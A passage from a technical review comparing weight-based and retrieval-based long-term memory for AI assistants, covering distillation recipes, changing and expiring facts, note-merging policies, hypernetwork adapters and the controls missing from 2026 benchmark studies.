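Plain fine-tuning looked hopeless with the 9-billion-parameter model, but the researchers repeated the comparison with a smaller and a larger one. These are the scores at age 0:

| System | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled weights | 57.4% | 59.9% | 62.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.9% | 36.9% | 58.3% |
| Retrieval | 45.6% | 47.8% | 47.4% |
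| All notes in the prompt | 48.0% | 51.9% | 61.4% |

Plain fine-tuning scores 11 points below retrieval on the 9-billion-parameter model and 11 points above it on the 27-billion-parameter model. With distillation, training beats retrieval on new facts at all three model sizes, but at 9 billion parameters it does worse than retrieval on facts twenty sessions old. A result for continual training therefore means little unless it is reported with the training recipe, the model and the age of the facts tested.

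Smaller choices within distillation also had large effects. When the teacher was the student's own snapshot from the previous session, errors built up across sessions. Switching to a frozen teacher raised accuracy from about 51% to 65% in a trial over the first ten sessions. The invented experiment should therefore tune the weight route on a stream of sessions, since a recipe that works for a single update may fail over forty updates.

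The practice refusals helped on some questions and hurt on others. In what appears to be a test of the plainly fine-tuned adapter, removing them cut accuracy on never-mentioned things from 88.4% to between 1% and 3%, and overall accuracy by about 14 to 16 points. But it raised accuracy on simple recall from 14.6% to 24.6% and on changed facts from 7.1% to 21.4%. The refusals had evidently taught the adapter to decline some questions it could have answered. A designer who adds them should report their effect on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

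The paper's estimate of the resources used omits the largest item. By its count, preparing the weight memory took 57 million more input tokens than preparing the retrieval store, but each question then used about 310 fewer. The weight memory therefore breaks even with retrieval after about 180,000 questions, and with putting the full history in the prompt after about 600.

These counts omit the distillation, as the researchers acknowledge. With 30 rounds per session and 60 questions per round, a user with 120 sessions needs 216,000 practice answers. If the teacher processed 3,000 tokens of notes for each answer, it would process about 650 million tokens in total, though caching the notes would avoid most of that. The 57 million figure also omits 30 million extra tokens that the model generated while writing practice questions. Answering took 1.0 GPU-hours with the trained weights and 0.9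 with retrieval, so the saving per question did not reduce computing time.

### Facts that change

A long stream also contains facts that replace earlier ones. Suppose that a notice in session 20 says that the Orrin ferry moved from Calder to Weyburn in March. The designer needs several kinds of probe, and they should not all have a new answer:

| Probe | Right answer before the notice | Right answer after it |
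|---|---|---|
| Which port does the ferry leave from? | Calder | Weyburn |
| Which port did it leave from in February? | Calder | Calder |
| Does a visitor staying in Weyburn need a taxi to the ferry? | Yes | No |
| As the ferry leaves from Calder, which town should I park in? | Calder | Weyburn, with a correction |
| Which island does the ferry serve? | Orrin | Orrin |

The question about February tests whether a system can still recall what was true then. *PACMI* (2026), a method for withdrawing outdated memories, distinguishes retraction from deletion because the old record is still the right answer to a question about an earlier time. A system that answers "Weyburn" for February has overwritten a true belief. If the designer sorts answers into new, old and neither, this question needs a separate count, because the old value is the correct one.

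The taxi question tests a conclusion that depended on the old value. Chao and colleagues found that memory systems find such indirect changes especially hard. They also found that a system may recognise that a memory is outdated without applying the new one. Finally, they found that questions that presuppose the old value easily mislead models, and the parking question tests for this.

A stored conclusion can remain in memory after the fact it was based on has changed. For example, the system may have saved the note "visitors in Weyburn need a taxi" in an earlier session. The note doesn't mention Calder, and a search for statements about the port may never find it. *PACMI* handles this by recording which memories depend on which, as older AI programs called truth maintenance systems did, but in its benchmark annotators supplied the links. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*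 (2026) tries to recover the links from ordinary text, which is closer to what an assistant would have to do.

The weight route has the same difficulty, and the training text can make it worse. If that text spelled out consequences of the ferry leaving from Calder, the model was trained on each one as a separate answer, which may be wrong after the ferry moves. The designer should therefore list the spelled-out consequences of every fact that will change, and check whether each route revises them.

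Some facts should stay the same, or a system could score well by distrusting everything old. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) has a good control for this, which gives an agent the same one-line memory in two versions of the world. A later record has withdrawn what the memory states in only one version, and the agent can tell which version it is in only by checking the source. In the invented experiment, the designer can choose at random which facts change and use the same probes for the rest.

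Other facts expire without being contradicted. Maya's hotel booking in Denver, for example, stops being useful after her stay. *Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) tests this with 909 invented user histories and questions asked both while a fact is valid and after it has expired. The strongest ordinary continual-learning method in the paper recalled 82% of valid facts but never declined to give an expired one.

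Both routes do badly on changing facts. The Amazon researchers built their own smaller test, with eight users, 20 sessions each and 520 questions, 173 of them about facts that changed. Text memories scored 66–69% on stable facts and 31% on changing ones, while a weight memory scored 29–31% and 8%. The weight memory lost a larger share of its accuracy, but its accuracy on stable facts was already so low that the test is weak evidence of how well weights trained with a better recipe would handle changes.

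### Merging old notes or adding new ones

How well a store handles changed facts depends on what its software does with old notes. An appending store adds "the ferry leaves from Weyburn" and keeps the old Calder note. A merging store combines the two notes or replaces the old one. This difference is large enough to distort a comparison between the routes.

In *Route to Remember*, the combined system's checker reported a conflict between the trained model's answer and the text store in 36% of cases when the store kept every note, but in only 1% when the store merged them. Most of the conflicts therefore came from how the store handled old values, though an experimenter who tested only the store that kept every note could easily have attributed them to the weights. Even with merging, the combined system did worse than the weights alone on HaluMem's memory-conflict questions, scoring 66.1% against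 76.0%.

Labelling old notes doesn't fully solve the problem. Databases usually keep an old record and mark it as superseded, but *MoM* (2026) explains why this works less well here. A language model decides which records concern the same thing and may get it wrong, and the model that answers can take in only part of the store. *Ground Truth First* compared dated versions of each fact with the same history written as ordinary prose. The model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly with the dated versions and 79 with the prose, because displaying the old versions showed the model outdated values. The gap is only seven questions, so it is suggestive at best.

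Systems that rewrite a limited set of notes have the opposite weakness. In *Supersede* (2026), an agent rewrites its notes after every session and can't go back to the original conversation. If it fails to overwrite an old value, the error stays in its notes, and if it overwrites too much, it can't recover the lost detail.

The weight route needs an update policy as well, and the designer should match it to the store's:

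| Policy | Retrieval route | Weight route |
|---|---|---|
| Append | Keep both notes, with dates | Train on each session as it comes, and rehearse old answers unchanged |
| Merge | Keep one note: "Weyburn since March, Calder before" | Train on the merged note, and correct the old answers before rehearsing them |
| Replace | Keep only the Weyburn note | Train on Weyburn only, and drop the old answers |

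The middle column is easy to carry out exactly. The right-hand one is harder because dropping an old answer from the training data doesn't remove it from the weights. Rehearsal shows how much the policy matters. When the Amazon researchers retrained a plainly fine-tuned adapter on old questions with their saved answers, accuracy at age 100 rose from 27% to 32%, but accuracy on changed facts dropped sharply because some of the saved answers were out of date and rehearsal taught the model those old values again.

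Their main comparison gave the two routes different policies. The retrieval system merged its notes, while the adapter trained on new material session by session. Merging used 19.6 million input tokens and 1.3 million generated ones, which should count toward retrieval's budget. For the storage question, the designer should give both routes the merged notes. For the system question, each route can use whichever policy did best on the extra facts, as long as the report names it.

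### Writing a session into weights in one pass

Several systems from 2026 use a hypernetwork to avoid training at each update. This separate network reads a session and outputs the weights of an adapter. A developer trains the hypernetwork once, and each update then takes a fraction of a second or a few seconds.

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, combine sessions with a gate that decides how much of the old memory to keep:

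new memory = z × old memory + (1 − z) × latest session

Here z lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for each number in the memory. The memory stays the same size no matter how many sessions it has processed. On PERMA, a multiple-choice test with ten simulated users, the system scored 85.5%, 13 points more than the same Qwen3-8B model with the full history in its prompt.

Both sides used the same model, histories and questions, but for each user tested, the gate had trained on correct answers from the other nine users, while the untouched model reading the history had no such training. Without the gate's training, averaging the sessions scored 45.5%, well below the roughly 61% that the model scored with no history. The same kind of gate also raised the score of SHINE, an earlier hypernetwork, from 28.6% to 84.3%.

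Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on a second benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, using gates trained only on PERMA. The lead over the full history shrank to about 5 points (36.3% against 31.1%), but this is better evidence for the weight route than the 13-point lead.

Accuracy on PERMA was 86.7% for questions asked right after an event and 86.5% for questions asked after later sessions, a much smaller drop than the steep losses under distillation. But a model with no history already scored about 61%, and the gate's practice may have raised that further, so forgetting could have lowered only part of the score.

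*Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* describes CLAM, which pairs a similar adapter with an ordinary search over past sessions. The paper's main control is good because the researchers tested the adapter alone, the search alone, and the adapter with that same search. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the adapter alone scored 22% to 24% across three models, the search alone 41% to 48%, and the two together 48% to 55%.

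The adapter helped most on questions where the search missed the evidence, adding 12 to 15 points. Given the correct passages, two of the models still gained about 5 points from the adapter, and the third gained nothing. The researchers conclude that the weights hold information that retrieval cannot supply.

Another possible explanation is that the adapters made the models better at answering questions about conversations in general. The hypernetwork learned from about 900,000 synthetic histories with similar types of questions, and each adapter includes a component that is the same for every conversation. An adapter of random numbers scored almost zero, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because random numbers don't contain anything learned from those questions. The tests also left out unanswerable questions. On changed facts, adding the adapter lowered the scores of two of the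 three models, although with about 30 questions the differences amount to two or three answers.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh compared their retention system with a retrieval manager given matched compute. Their adapter, which lets each stored fact fade at its own rate, scored 0.56 on a balanced measure of recall and expiry, compared with 0.50 for retrieval. However, the main tests used the same fixed sentence forms for facts and questions, with placeholders instead of real names, and the model had only 1.7 billion parameters. The result concerns storing and expiring single values, so it doesn't show whether the model would use those values in other contexts.

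*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent with both a text memory and an adapter that changes as the agent works. Setting the adapter to zero is a convenient way to get a control with text memory only, but the underlying model went through reinforcement learning with the adapter in place and may have come to depend on it. A fair control would need the same amount of training without the adapter.

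For the hypernetworks, the most useful missing control is an adapter built from a different user's history, which would have the same general practice and the same shape but none of the right facts. If Maya's assistant answers almost as well with another user's adapter, most of the gain doesn't come from remembering Maya. In the invented experiment, the unrelated-training arm can serve as this control if the designer gives it a stream with the same number of sessions and tests it at the same ages.
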